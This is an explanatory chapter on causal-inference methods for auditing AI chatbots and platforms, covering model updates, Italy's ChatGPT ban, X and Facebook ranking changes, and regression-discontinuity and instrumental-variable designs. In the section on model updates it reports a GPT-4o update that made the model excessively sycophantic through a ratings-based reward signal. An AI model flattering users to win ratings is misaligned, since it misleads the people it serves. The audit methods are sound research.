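Suppose weekly conversations per 100 people were 10, 12 and 11 in a country that then restricted a chatbot, 8, 10 and 9 in a second country, and 14, 16 and 15 in a third. A weighted average, with two-thirds of the weight on the second country and one-third on the third, matches the first country's history exactly. If the second and third countries then record 9 and 18, the same weights give a synthetic figure of 12 for the first country. If it actually records 7, the estimated loss is 5 weekly conversations per 100 people. In practice, three weeks is too short a history, since weights can fit it by luck. To judge the uncertainty, the auditor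 can repeat the calculation for countries that had no restriction and see how often the gap is as large.

### Does the gap between groups change with the model?

An auditor can study how a system responds to an attribute by checking whether an update changed the gap between two groups. In the earlier log, 20% of requests in language A and 50% of those in language B are risky. The table compares the old model with two possible replacements. All three models refuse 2% of benign requests.

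| Model | Risky requests refused, A / B | Overall refusals, A | Overall refusals, B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 20% / 20% | 5.6% | 11.0% | 5.4 |
| New, stricter in B only | 20% / 26% | 5.6% | 14.0% | 8.4 |
| New, stricter in both | 40% / 40% | 9.6% | 21.0% | 11.4 |

If the new model is stricter in B only, the gap widens by 3.0 points, which equals the ATT calculated earlier. The 5.4 points that come from topics are the same before and after the update, so they cancel out. The auditor therefore doesn't need the record of topics that matching would require.

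If the new model is stricter in both languages, the gap widens by 6.0 points even though language has no effect on the model's refusals, because the model has become stricter about topics that speakers of B raise more often. Differences in topic cancel only if both models respond to topics in the same way, which an update may well change. Comparing refusals within each topic before and after the update solves the problem in this example. Requests on the same topic may still differ between the languages, but the comparison remains valid as long as those differences affect refusals equally under both models, which is a weaker assumption than unconfoundedness.

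This design measures only change. A gap that stays the same may mean that both models are fair or that both are equally unfair.

### What else changes when a model does

Updates often combine several changes. *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (Zhang, Bui et al., 2026) describes a 54-day experiment on a Google tool that designs app and website screens from written requests. Midway through, the platform replaced the mix of models in its default mode with a single newer one. In the control group, server errors fell from 1.303% to 0.328%, the share of tasks that finished within a minute rose from 47.4% to 53.2%, and code exports rose from 0.99% to 1.61% of screens. The paper doesn't attribute these changes to the upgrade, because traffic and the season changed too.

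The experiment tested a new planning step, which increased server errors. The step added about 0.05 percentage points to the error rate both before and after the upgrade. Relative to the control group, errors were 4.1% higher before the upgrade (with an interval that included zero) and 15.6% higher after it. The relative increase grew because the control group's error rate had fallen by three-quarters, so the upgrade seems to have made the planning step riskier only in relative terms.

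The users may also change. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) examined Bing Copilot, Microsoft's search chatbot, over six months of 2024. Lookups of simple facts fell from 62.4% of tasks to 49.2%, but individual users barely changed their habits. The trends came mostly from new users who differed from earlier ones. An auditor who compared months before and after an update in that period could easily mistake a change in who used the system for an effect of the update. Limiting the comparison to people who used the system both before and after the update excludes the newcomers, but it also excludes anyone who left because of the update.

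*Who's in Charge?* (2026) had several of these problems. It classified more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with Claude, looking for signs that the conversation could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. This measure depends on both what users ask for and what Claude writes. The rate of conversations with these signs rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, close to the releases of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.

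The paper does not attribute the rise to the new models alone, partly because the rate rose over months instead of jumping at release. That isn't decisive, because users switching models gradually would also spread a jump over time. The rate also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain the rise. Better models may also have raised the rate by giving people fewer ordinary failures to complain about. If 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are worrying and 200 complaints about failures disappear, the worrying share rises from 5% to 6.25%, even though the number of worrying conversations stays the same.

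Operators' claims about their own updates are ambiguous in the same way. OpenAI estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of responses that fell short of its mental-health guidelines by 65% in live traffic. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) dates the update to 3 October 2025. Rates in live traffic can fall because the model improved or because people asked different things. OpenAI says in the GPT-5.1 system card that live measurements capture shifts in users' behaviour, while its offline tests concentrate on long, difficult conversations close to a worst case. The offline tests hold the conversations fixed but don't show how often such conversations occur.

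An update that the operator later withdraws is easier to study, because the outcome should change after the release and change back after the withdrawal, and a coincidence is unlikely to produce both changes on the right dates. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update that had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. According to *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), the company blamed a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. An auditor with ChatGPT's logs could estimate how a few days of flattery affected users, for example whether they came back more often. WildChat would be of little help, because its conversations went through the API and probably missed the update.

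GPT-4o's later withdrawals would be harder to use as natural experiments. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), OpenAI removed the model when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, restored it after users objected, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. Notice gives people time to change their habits before the event, so their usage in that period is a less reliable baseline. In September 2025, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected. A log that records only the selected model would therefore be wrong most often for these conversations, which are the ones that matter most to an audit of flattery.

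Labels can also drift if another model assigns them. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) ran the same test with GPT-4o as the judge in May and June 2026. A measure of the judge's influence averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May and was exactly zero in all eight in June, although the dated version name was the same. The paper concludes that the model had changed without notice. Eight exact zeros could also have come from a fault in the surrounding software, but either cause would have made the labels inconsistent for an auditor who labelled each month's conversations as they arrived. Auditors can avoid this by labelling both periods in one batch, preferably with an open model they run themselves.

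Unannounced changes to the audited model are an old problem. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported that the June version of GPT-4 answered fewer sensitive questions than the March version. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) found a sudden shift in GPT-4o's answers on 2 October 2024 that coincided with a switch between two dated versions, but other shifts had no known cause. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tracked Mistral's chatbot before and after a product change in September 2026 in which users saw little more than a renamed option. The chatbot's judgements became more cautious, and on five of eight measures the daily values after the change were all higher or all lower than those before it. These studies repeated fixed questions and did not use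 logs, but an auditor can run such questions every day to learn when to look for a sudden change in the logged data.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks from 1 April 2023, citing privacy concerns. Two studies used the block to estimate ChatGPT's effect on its users. Their data are public records of programming on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. These records don't show who used ChatGPT.

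*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 developers in Italy, Austria and France on the Monday and Tuesday before and after Italy's ChatGPT ban. Among Italian developers who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a software release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points relative to the other countries, about half the average of 2.4%. Types of activity that ChatGPT can't help with did not change, which supports the design.

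However, the estimate is fragile. It is the only statistically significant one of eight, which cover four measures of output in each of two groups of developers. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 10% to a loss of about 90%. The effect also disappeared within days.

To explain the quick recovery, Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with synthetic controls built from other European Union countries. On the first working day of the ban, Italian searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, were 52 points above the synthetic control on a 100-point index. The difference averaged 21 points over the week. Use of Tor bridges, which are hard-to-block entry points to an anonymity network, rose by about 9%. Many developers probably regained access through these tools, so the study measures the effect of the ban, which is probably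 smaller than the effect of losing ChatGPT.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) follows 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after. It estimates that losing access reduced productivity by 6.4% and the uptake of new programming languages by 8.4%. When access returned, activities such as reviewing and discussing other people's code rose by 9.6%. Novices' productivity benefited most from ChatGPT. But a 2024 study by Kreitmeir and Raschky, as described in *Beyond Code*, compared four days on either side of the ban and found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output. In that study, less experienced developers did better without ChatGPT.

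Analyses of Italy's ChatGPT ban have variously estimated that developers' output fell by about half, fell by 6% or did not fall overall, and they found opposite effects on novices. They measured different outcomes over different periods. The 6% estimate is the most believable, since few developers could have depended on a four-month-old chatbot enough for losing it to halve their output. But Italy is the only treated country, so the analyses would also attribute to the ban anything else that affected Italian developers that spring.

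### Engagement on X after July 2024

Elon Musk, the owner of the social network X, endorsed Donald Trump for president on 13 July 2024, shortly after an attempt to assassinate Trump. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) examined whether X began to favour Musk's posts. They could observe only views, retweets and likes, which depend on how other people react as well as on how X treats the posts.

They collected data from 1 January to 25 October 2024. Using a change-point test, which adds up deviations from the average to find where a series shifts, they found a break in Musk's engagement around the date of the endorsement. They used difference-in-differences to compare Musk with other prominent political accounts, including those of Tucker Carlson, Bernie Sanders and Kamala Harris. The last column below shows Musk's growth divided by that of the other accounts.

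| | Musk | Other accounts | Musk relative to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | +138% | +57% | +52% |
| Retweets | +238% | +152% | +34% |
| Likes | +186% | +130% | +24% |

*New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* (Iyer, 2024) reports an estimate from the model that Musk's extra gain was about 6.4 million views. This estimate assumes that Musk's views would otherwise have grown by the same number as the other accounts' views. But he averaged about 4.43 million more views than they did before the break, so if his views had grown by the same 57% as theirs, that gap would have widened by about 2.5 million. Proportional growth shared with the other accounts would therefore account for roughly two-fifths of the 6.4 million.

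A second comparison covered 56,184 posts from five popular accounts in each party. The break came on 14 July, after which Republican accounts received about 952,300 additional views. There was no significant partisan difference in retweets.

A change in X's algorithm is only one explanation. An assassination attempt and an endorsement by the platform's owner would draw attention to Musk under any ranking system. News also affected the comparison accounts. Joe Biden left the race eight days later and Harris replaced him, which probably raised her engagement and made Musk's relative gain look smaller. X had restricted researchers' access to data, so posts may be missing. An unchanged algorithm can also favour accounts that start to behave differently. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) found that right-leaning accounts reached wider audiences in ranked feeds than in chronological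 ones. Its feeds were collected after Musk bought the company but before it became X. The paper suggests that these accounts possibly gained reach because they posted more agitating content and received attention from Musk, not because of their politics.

Some evidence supports a deliberate change. Graham and Andrejevic point to reports that Musk had about 80 engineers boost his posts in 2023. Relative to the other accounts, Musk's views also grew more than his likes and retweets, while a surge of enthusiasm for him should have raised all three. But an ordinary recommender might produce the same pattern by showing popular posts to people who care less about them. Graham and Andrejevic accept that nobody can be sure without access to X's internal systems. An auditor with the ranking logs could check whether similar posts by Musk received higher scores after 13 July.

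### Facebook's emergency changes during an experiment

Unrecorded changes to a system can affect randomised studies too. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) assigned some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to reverse-chronological feeds during the 2020 US election and measured the system's effect on users from 24 September to 23 December. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the usual ranked feed than in the chronological one.

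In the middle of the experiment, Meta, which owns both platforms, introduced 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect of these changes in a separate Meta dataset of views of links to more than a thousand news sources. Untrustworthy sources' share of news views was about 24% lower between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021 than in the surrounding months. Bagchi and colleagues conclude that the emergency changes may account for a considerable part of the difference that Guess and colleagues reported.

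A rough calculation suggests that, without the emergency changes, the ranked feed would have reduced untrustworthy content by 32% instead of 41%. If the untrustworthy share in the chronological feed is set to 100, the ranked feed averaged 59.1. If the emergency changes cut the ranked feed's share by 24% for the last 51 of the study's 91 days, ordinary ranking would have averaged about 68. The calculation assumes that the changes didn't affect the chronological feed and that the two studies' measures are comparable, although Guess and colleagues classified sources by users' records of misinformation reports, while Bagchi and colleagues used ratings of news outlets.

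Bagchi and colleagues' own evidence is an interrupted time series with no comparison group. The drop began on election day, when people's reading would have changed anyway. They note that a surge in election misinformation may have hidden part of the effect of the algorithm changes, but a surge in mainstream election coverage would have exaggerated it. The drop ended around the time Facebook returned to its earlier algorithm in March 2021, which supports their case.

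In a reply summarised in Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, Guess and colleagues stood by their conclusions and stressed that the comparison was with the ranking Facebook used at the time. Their original paper had already said that a different ranking system might have given different results. Meta maintained that it had been open about the emergency measures. Michael Wagner, the study's independent observer, said Facebook had announced the measures publicly but the researchers had not discussed them much.

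Guess and colleagues are right that their comparison is valid for those three months, because random assignment made the two groups comparable throughout. But many readers wanted to know the effect of Facebook's normal ranking, and the control group saw a different ranking for more than half of the study. Outsiders can't fully correct for this because Meta has not published the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes.

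## Regression discontinuity at score and age thresholds

Regression discontinuity estimates the effect of a decision by comparing nearly identical cases that a system treats differently. Suppose a moderation classifier scores each post from 0 to 1, and the platform removes posts that score 0.90 or more. Posts at 0.899 and 0.901 are probably about equally objectionable, but the platform removes only the second, so comparing such posts can help estimate the effect of removal. Many automated systems produce cases like these every day, so unlike natural experiments, the method doesn't depend on something changing at a particular time.

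Automated systems suit this design because software calculates a precise score (the running variable), applies the cutoff consistently and can log both. The design requires only that average potential outcomes change smoothly with the score near the cutoff, so that any jump in average observed outcomes there comes from the treatment. Matching, by contrast, requires a record of everything that affects both treatment and outcome.

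### Sharp and fuzzy designs

In a sharp design, every case at or above the cutoff gets the treatment and no case below it does. With S for the score and c for the cutoff, the effect is:

Effect at the cutoff = E[Y | S just above c] − E[Y | S just below c]

In a fuzzy design, crossing the cutoff makes the treatment more likely but not certain. Suppose a chatbot's software replaces the reply with a fixed refusal if a safety classifier scores the user's message at 0.80 or more. The model itself also refuses some lower-scoring messages, and the operator exempts some security researchers from the filter.

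| | Just below 0.80 | Just above 0.80 | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 15% | 75% | +60 points |
| User wrote again | 52% | 43% | −9 points |

The filter determines the treatment in 60 of every 100 conversations at the cutoff. The other 40 would have gone the same way on either side, so the whole drop of 9 must come from those 60:

Effect = jump in outcome / jump in treatment = −9/60 = −15 percentage points

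This is a local average treatment effect (LATE), the average effect among units whose treatment the cutoff changes. It doesn't cover the exempt researchers or the messages that the model refuses anyway. The calculation uses the cutoff as an instrument, so we have to assume that crossing 0.80 affects users only through the refusal and never makes a refusal less likely.

### Choosing a window and checking the comparison

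Few messages score almost exactly 0.80, so the auditor has to include some further away. Suppose the share of users who write again falls by 1 point for every 0.01 rise in the score, with or without a refusal. An auditor who compared the average outcome for scores between 0.75 and 0.80 with the average for scores between 0.80 and 0.85 would find a 5-point drop even if refusals had no effect.

Local linear regression deals with this by fitting a separate line on each side and measuring the gap between the lines at the cutoff:

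Y = a + τA + b(S − c) + d(S − c)A + ε

A is 1 at or above the cutoff and 0 below it, so τ is the jump in the outcome at the cutoff. In a fuzzy design, the auditor also fits the equation with the treatment in place of the outcome, then divides the jump in the outcome by the jump in the treatment. Messages closer to the cutoff usually get more weight. With a bandwidth h, the common triangular weight is 1 − |S − c|/h, so if h is 0.05, a message 0.01 from the cutoff has a weight of 0.8 and one 0.04 away has a weight of 0.2.

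A wide bandwidth risks bias because a straight line may fit poorly over a long range, but a narrow bandwidth leaves little data. Standard software picks the bandwidth that should minimise the average squared error, and auditors normally check that other widths give similar results.

The main threat is manipulation, where people place themselves exactly on one side of the cutoff, because those on the two sides may then differ. Influencing the score without controlling it exactly is harmless, as when a student studies harder but still can't choose an exact exam mark. Auditors look for manipulation with a test that the economist Justin McCrary proposed in 2008, which checks whether the number of cases jumps at the cutoff. Suppose 1,000 first messages score just above 0.80 and 1,000 just below, and 200 of the refused users reword theirs until it scores just under 0.80. The log then has 1,000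 messages above the cutoff and 1,200 below, and the lower group contains extra persistent users. Auditors can avoid this problem by using only each person's first attempt.

Auditors also check that features fixed before the treatment, such as the account's age or earlier violations, don't jump at the cutoff (covariate balance). They can repeat the analysis at false cutoffs, where no jump should appear.

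### Wikipedia's flags for damaging edits

*Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2021), an early study of this kind, measured how a tool called RCFilters affected the moderators who used it on 23 language editions of Wikipedia between January 2019 and March 2020. A machine-learning system, ORES, scores how likely each edit is to be damaging, and RCFilters puts a coloured flag beside edits whose scores pass certain thresholds. Moderators then decide whether to revert the edit. The study compared edits that scored within 0.03 of a threshold and counted reverts within 48 hours.

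At the lowest flag, "maybe damaging," the probability of a revert rose from about 5.7% to 17%. At "likely damaging" it rose from about 25% to 47%, and at "very likely damaging" from about 73% to 80%. The highest threshold gives the weakest evidence, because on some editions bots reverted edits that crossed it. The design is sharp for the flag itself, but the data don't show whether a moderator saw it. Moderators had to turn the tool on, and by default it didn't display the lowest flag.

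The study also examined whether flags changed the gap between editors whom moderators tend to distrust and those they tend to trust. Moderators can see whether an editor has an account and whether a registered editor has created a profile, called a user page.

| Flag | Editors | Reverted just below | Reverted just above | Jump, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | Unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% | 5.7 |
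| Maybe damaging | Registered | 4.6% | 14.3% | 9.7 |
| Likely damaging | Unregistered | 33.5% | 50.2% | 16.7 |
| Likely damaging | Registered | 15.5% | 44.5% | 29.0 |
| Maybe damaging | Registered, no user page | 5.6% | 18.1% | 12.5 |
| Maybe damaging | Registered, with user page | 4.0% | 7.4% | 3.4 |

Flags narrowed the gap in revert rates between unregistered and registered editors from 8.9 points to 4.9 at the lowest threshold, and from 18.0 to 5.7 at the middle one. Moderators reverted more edits from both groups, but the increase was larger for registered editors because flags drew attention to edits of theirs that moderators had previously let pass. The gap between editors with and without user pages instead grew from 1.6 points to 10.7 at the lowest threshold, and the study detected no difference in the flags' effect on these two groups at the higher thresholds.

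Model bias probably doesn't explain the unequal treatment of unflagged edits. TeBlunthuis and colleagues found that ORES is biased against unregistered editors. If ORES overstates how damaging their edits are, those edits should on average be less harmful than registered editors' edits with the same score. Yet just below the lowest threshold, moderators reverted unregistered editors' edits about three times as often. Moderators may have been reacting to the missing account, but the study can't prove this, because the threshold makes only flagging nearly random. Registered and unregistered editors may still differ in ways that ORES misses.

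The exact sizes of the jumps are uncertain. At the lowest threshold, the overall jump of about 11 points is larger than the jump for either unregistered or registered editors, which can't happen if the mix of editors is the same on both sides of the threshold. The mismatch is more likely to come from the percentages being predictions from separately fitted models than from a sudden change in who was editing.

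TeBlunthuis and colleagues also report that flags made reverts of unregistered editors slightly less controversial. At the middle threshold, the share of reverts that a third editor later undid fell from 3.08% to 2.81%. But this analysis includes only reverted edits, and those just above the threshold include some that moderators would have left alone without the flag. The small improvement may therefore not mean that moderators judged the same edits more accurately.

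### Facebook's deletion of comments

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022), the other early study, also measured how a system affects its users. It covered 412 million public comments by adult Facebook users in the United States between June and August 2022. A classifier scored comments for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold from anyone who hadn't chosen to see all comments. It deleted comments that scored above a higher threshold and warned their authors. The design was fuzzy because Facebook could also delete low-scoring comments that users had reported, and other systems exempted some high-scoring ones.

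The study took each user's first comment within 0.05 of a threshold and counted how many of that user's later comments Facebook hid or deleted. Among people with no recent violations, deletion reduced this number by 0.117 over the next seven days (95% interval 0.084 to 0.151). Users just below the threshold averaged 0.23 such comments, so deletion roughly halved later violations.

Much of that drop came from people commenting less. Deletion reduced the number of later comments by 4.6, from a baseline of 13. If violations had simply fallen in proportion to comments, they would have dropped by about 0.08, or two-thirds of the measured effect. On these figures, the violation rate fell from about 1.8 to 1.3 per 100 comments. (This is only a rough calculation, because the baselines include users whose treatment the threshold didn't determine.)

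Longer follow-up periods give better evidence of deterrence. After 28 days, the estimated loss of comments had shrunk to 2.0, with an interval that included zero, while the reduction in violations had grown to 0.192. People seem to have returned to commenting without making up for the missed violations. These counts are cumulative, and about 60% of the 28-day reduction in violations appeared in the first week, so deletion probably prevented far fewer violations per week after that, although Horta Ribeiro and colleagues call the effect long-lasting. The comparison between the first week and the full 28 days is imperfect because fewer users had 28 days of data.

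Deletion also affected other people. In threads with 20 or fewer comments beforehand, it reduced later violations by 0.95, from a baseline of 1.5. The estimate was similar (0.88) when the study left out the original commenter. The study found no clear effect in longer threads.

These estimates compare deletion with hiding because comments just below the deletion threshold had already passed the hiding threshold. Deletion also came with a warning, so the study can't separate the effect of losing the comment from the effect of the warning. At the lower threshold, which compares hiding with no action, the estimated effect of hiding on later violations over seven days was +0.007, with an interval from −0.011 to +0.026. A large reduction in violations at this threshold is therefore unlikely. Adding the two estimates wouldn't give the effect of deletion compared with no action, because hiding might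 have a larger effect for the worse comments near the deletion threshold.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found no sign of manipulation in the density of scores, and moderate changes to the bandwidth made little difference to their results. They also repeated all 48 analyses using behaviour from before the moderated comment, which the treatment could not have affected, and found no significant jumps.

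A later experiment also found that hiding content did little to change behaviour. Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, randomly assigned 100,000 users of the neighbourhood network Nextdoor to see or not see posts and comments that scored 0.70 or more for toxicity. Filtering cut views of offensive posts by 95% but did not significantly change how often people visited or what they posted. Unlike the Facebook user-level analysis, which measured how hiding a comment affects its author, this experiment measured how filtering affects viewers.

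### Community Notes

Several later studies also measure a system's effect on users, using a cutoff on X. In X's Community Notes programme, volunteers write notes on misleading posts, and an algorithm scores them by whether people with different viewpoints rate them helpful. Notes that score at least 0.40 can appear publicly. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) used this threshold to study engagement with the posts. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024) used it to study whether users deleted their misleading posts, and found that the odds of deletion were 103% higher when a note was displayed.

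In *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025) asked whether publishing people's first note makes them more likely to write another. They estimated an increase of 9.6 percentage points, but the interval ran from −3.3 to +23.5, so the data are compatible with no effect or a large one. They found no significant jumps at false cutoffs of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.45.

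X keeps a published note public until its score falls to 0.39, so 77.9% of notes scoring between 0.39 and the 0.40 cutoff had been public at some point. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues therefore dropped notes within 0.01 of the cutoff, which researchers call a "donut" design.

The running variable may be a bigger problem. The study used each note's final score, because recalculating the score at every earlier moment would have taken too much computing power. Publication shows a note to more people, whose ratings may then change its score. If so, the treatment affects the running variable, and notes on the two sides of 0.40 may no longer be comparable. An auditor should use the score at the moment the system acted, which is easy to log at the time but can take a lot of computation to reconstruct.

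*Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) used the cutoff less directly. In one difference-in-differences check, it compared corrected users with people whose posts had undisplayed notes scoring at least 0.35. It found no detectable change in how much corrected users posted.

### What happens away from the cutoff

A regression discontinuity estimate applies to borderline cases. Deleting a comment that Facebook's classifier scores just above the threshold for a threat may discourage its author, but deleting an obvious threat from a committed troll may not. Effects can also vary between thresholds. On Wikipedia, which has three, the jump in reverts was about twice as large at the middle threshold as at the lowest.

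The design also can't show whether the scores are fair. Suppose a safety classifier adds 0.10 to the score of any message in a certain dialect. A harmless message that scores 0.72 in standard English scores 0.82 in the dialect, and the filter blocks it because it is above the 0.80 cutoff. An auditor who compares messages on either side of the cutoff can correctly estimate what blocking does to users of each dialect without noticing the extra 0.10. To find it, the auditor has to compare the scores of equivalent messages in the two dialects.

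People may also change their behaviour because a threshold exists, even if they never cross it. *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* (Imai, Nishida and Okamoto, 2026) separates this response from the effect of treatment at the cutoff. It reanalyses an experiment in Malawi that offered some students a cash award for scoring in the top 15% on an exam. Among students at the cutoff, receiving the award appeared to raise later test scores, but the offer had a negative effect more than twice as large, possibly because the target discouraged students. Separating the two effects requires extra assumptions about how students would have ranked without the offer. Similarly, an auditor might find that a chatbot's refusals have little effect on users at the cutoff, even if the filter's existence has deterred many people from asking about sensitive subjects.

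Many systems don't apply one cutoff to one score. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that machine-learning systems often divide cases using many features at once, and that human decision-makers may not follow the result. When a system uses many features, the auditor can use the final decision score, if the system computes one, or Yusuke Narita and Kohei Yata's instrumental-variables method for algorithmic rules. When decision-makers don't always follow the result, the auditor needs a fuzzy regression discontinuity design.

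### Possible cutoffs inside a chatbot

Safety filters, model routers and usage caps could provide thresholds for an audit. In each of the following hypothetical cases, the audit measures the system's effect on users.

A safety filter with a cutoff of 0.80 would work as in the earlier example, provided the log keeps the original score and the cutoff in force that day. If the same cutoff also triggered a warning, a human review or a switch to another model, the auditor would be estimating the combined effect of everything it triggered, not the effect of the filter alone. A moderation score added to the log later, as in WildChat, can't replace the original score unless the system used it to decide what to do.

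A router might send requests with a difficulty score above 0.50 to a larger model and the rest to a smaller one. An auditor could then estimate how the larger model affects user satisfaction for requests scoring near 0.50. Routers may also consider server load or the user's subscription plan, which would make the design fuzzy. If a conversation stays with the model that handled its first message, the auditor should not treat later messages as new cases, because the first reply has already influenced them.

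Usage caps are less promising because people can track their own usage. Suppose a service switches users to a weaker model after 50 messages a day. If they can see a countdown, some will ask their hardest questions before the switch and others will stop at 50. The users and their requests then change at the same point as the model. A sharp drop in the number of users between the 50th and 51st messages, or a sudden change in topic, would be a warning sign. A cap based on the amount of computation used would be harder to anticipate.

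### ChatGPT's age rule

OpenAI documents one threshold in ChatGPT, the age of 18. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), users get a more restricted version if they give their age as 13 to 17 or if OpenAI's system estimates that they are under 18. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says the estimate can override a stated birth date and change over time, and that adults can leave the teen version by verifying their age with a selfie or identity document.

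An auditor inside OpenAI could compare ChatGPT's refusal rates in the weeks before and after users' 18th birthdays. This would measure how the system responds to a user attribute, which regression discontinuity studies of AI systems rarely do. Suppose ChatGPT refuses 4.0% of requests just before the birthday and 2.8% just after, and the share of accounts in the teen version falls by 40 percentage points. The teen version then adds 1.2/0.4 = 3 percentage points to the refusal rate for the accounts that switch. The design must be fuzzy because the age prediction may move an account out of the teen version before the user turns 18 or keep it there afterward, and OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* says automatic transitions are still rolling out.

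Misreported ages are the most obvious threat. A 15-year-old who wants the adult version may enter a birth date that makes them just over 18, so a comparison by stated age at sign-up would put children on the adult side. The auditor could instead follow only accounts that people opened well before their stated 18th birthday, which excludes anyone who lied to get adult access immediately. Some of the remaining dates will still be false, but the auditor will be comparing the same accounts before and after that birthday.

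People may also save certain questions until they turn 18, or ask different ones because they have left school or started work. The auditor should check whether topics change at that birthday. Sending the same prompts to both versions would avoid this problem when estimating refusals.

Several rules also change at once. Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that the teen version avoids romantic language and gives more frequent reminders to take a break. It also restricts some sensitive content, carries no advertising and can be subject to parental controls. If people use ChatGPT more after turning 18, an auditor can't tell from the cutoff which of these changes caused the increase, or whether something else in their lives did.

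The age-prediction score could provide a second design, since users would find it hard to adjust their scores precisely. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals such as the account's age, the user's stated age and the times of day the user is active, but gives no numerical cutoff, so outsiders can't use this design without the company's help. OpenAI also defaults to the safer version when it is unsure or has incomplete information, so an auditor would need to know whether those accounts bypass the normal cutoff.

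Even with the scores, the auditor would have to allow for adults who leave the teen version by verifying their age. If half the adults just above the cutoff verify and no minors can, minors will make up a larger share of the teen-version accounts left just above the cutoff than of the accounts just below it. The auditor should therefore group accounts by their score at the first prediction, whatever happens later, and treat verification as one reason the design is fuzzy.

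The log must also contain the quantity the system acted on. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026), a study of models that take speech as input, warns that a model's yes-or-no answer about whether a speaker is under a certain age can disagree with the age it gives when asked directly. If the safeguards depend on the yes-or-no answer, treatment may not jump at an estimated age of 18.

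A documented age rule may not produce a jump in what users experience at the threshold. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes tests by an institute at Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. On an account linked to a parent, a tester posing as a 13-year-old discussed harming herself for 15 minutes without triggering a parental alert, though some other protections worked. An auditor who wants to know how alerts affect teenagers must first check that alerts become less common at 18. If they are almost equally rare on both sides, the fuzzy estimate divides by a number close to zero, and a small random difference in outcomes can look like a large effect.

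## Instrumental variables

An instrument is a variable that affects the outcome only by shifting the treatment. The cutoff in a fuzzy regression discontinuity is one example, but an instrument doesn't need a threshold. In a typical medical example, researchers offer a drug to a random half of patients, and some don't take it. Those who take it may differ from those who don't, but the offer is random, so researchers can estimate the drug's effect from how the offer changed uptake and outcomes.

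### The Wald ratio

Suppose an operator tests a new system prompt that asks the model to be friendly, and uses it in a random half of conversations. Athey and colleagues note that such a prompt works like an instrument, because it makes replies friendlier on average but not in every case. An auditor wants to know whether a friendly reply makes the user more likely to write again, which is an effect of the system on the user. Let Z be 1 under the new prompt and 0 under the old one, let T be 1 if the reply is friendly, and let T(1) and T(0) be the values T would take under the new and old prompts. The method requires four assumptions:

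- Relevance: the new prompt changes the share of friendly replies.
- Independence: Z is unrelated to the potential outcomes and to T(1) and T(0), as random assignment ensures.
- Exclusion: the prompt affects whether users write again only by changing whether the reply is friendly.
- Monotonicity: the new prompt never makes a friendly reply unfriendly, so T(1) ≥ T(0).

| Reply | Share of conversations | Wrote again, old prompt | Wrote again, new prompt |
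|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly under both prompts | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Friendly only under the new prompt | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| Unfriendly under both prompts | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| All | 100% | 41% | 43% |

The log doesn't show which row a conversation belongs to. It shows only that the new prompt raised the share of friendly replies from 30% to 50% and the share of users who wrote again from 41% to 43%. By exclusion, the prompt can't change the outcome where it doesn't change the friendliness of the reply, and monotonicity rules out a fourth row of replies that became unfriendly. The whole 2-point rise must therefore come from the 20% of conversations in the second row:

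E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0] = Pr(T(1) > T(0)) × E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T(1) > T(0)]

That 20% equals the rise in the share of friendly replies. Dividing by it gives the Wald ratio:

LATE = { E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0] } / { E[T | Z = 1] − E[T | Z = 0] } = 2/20 = 10 percentage points

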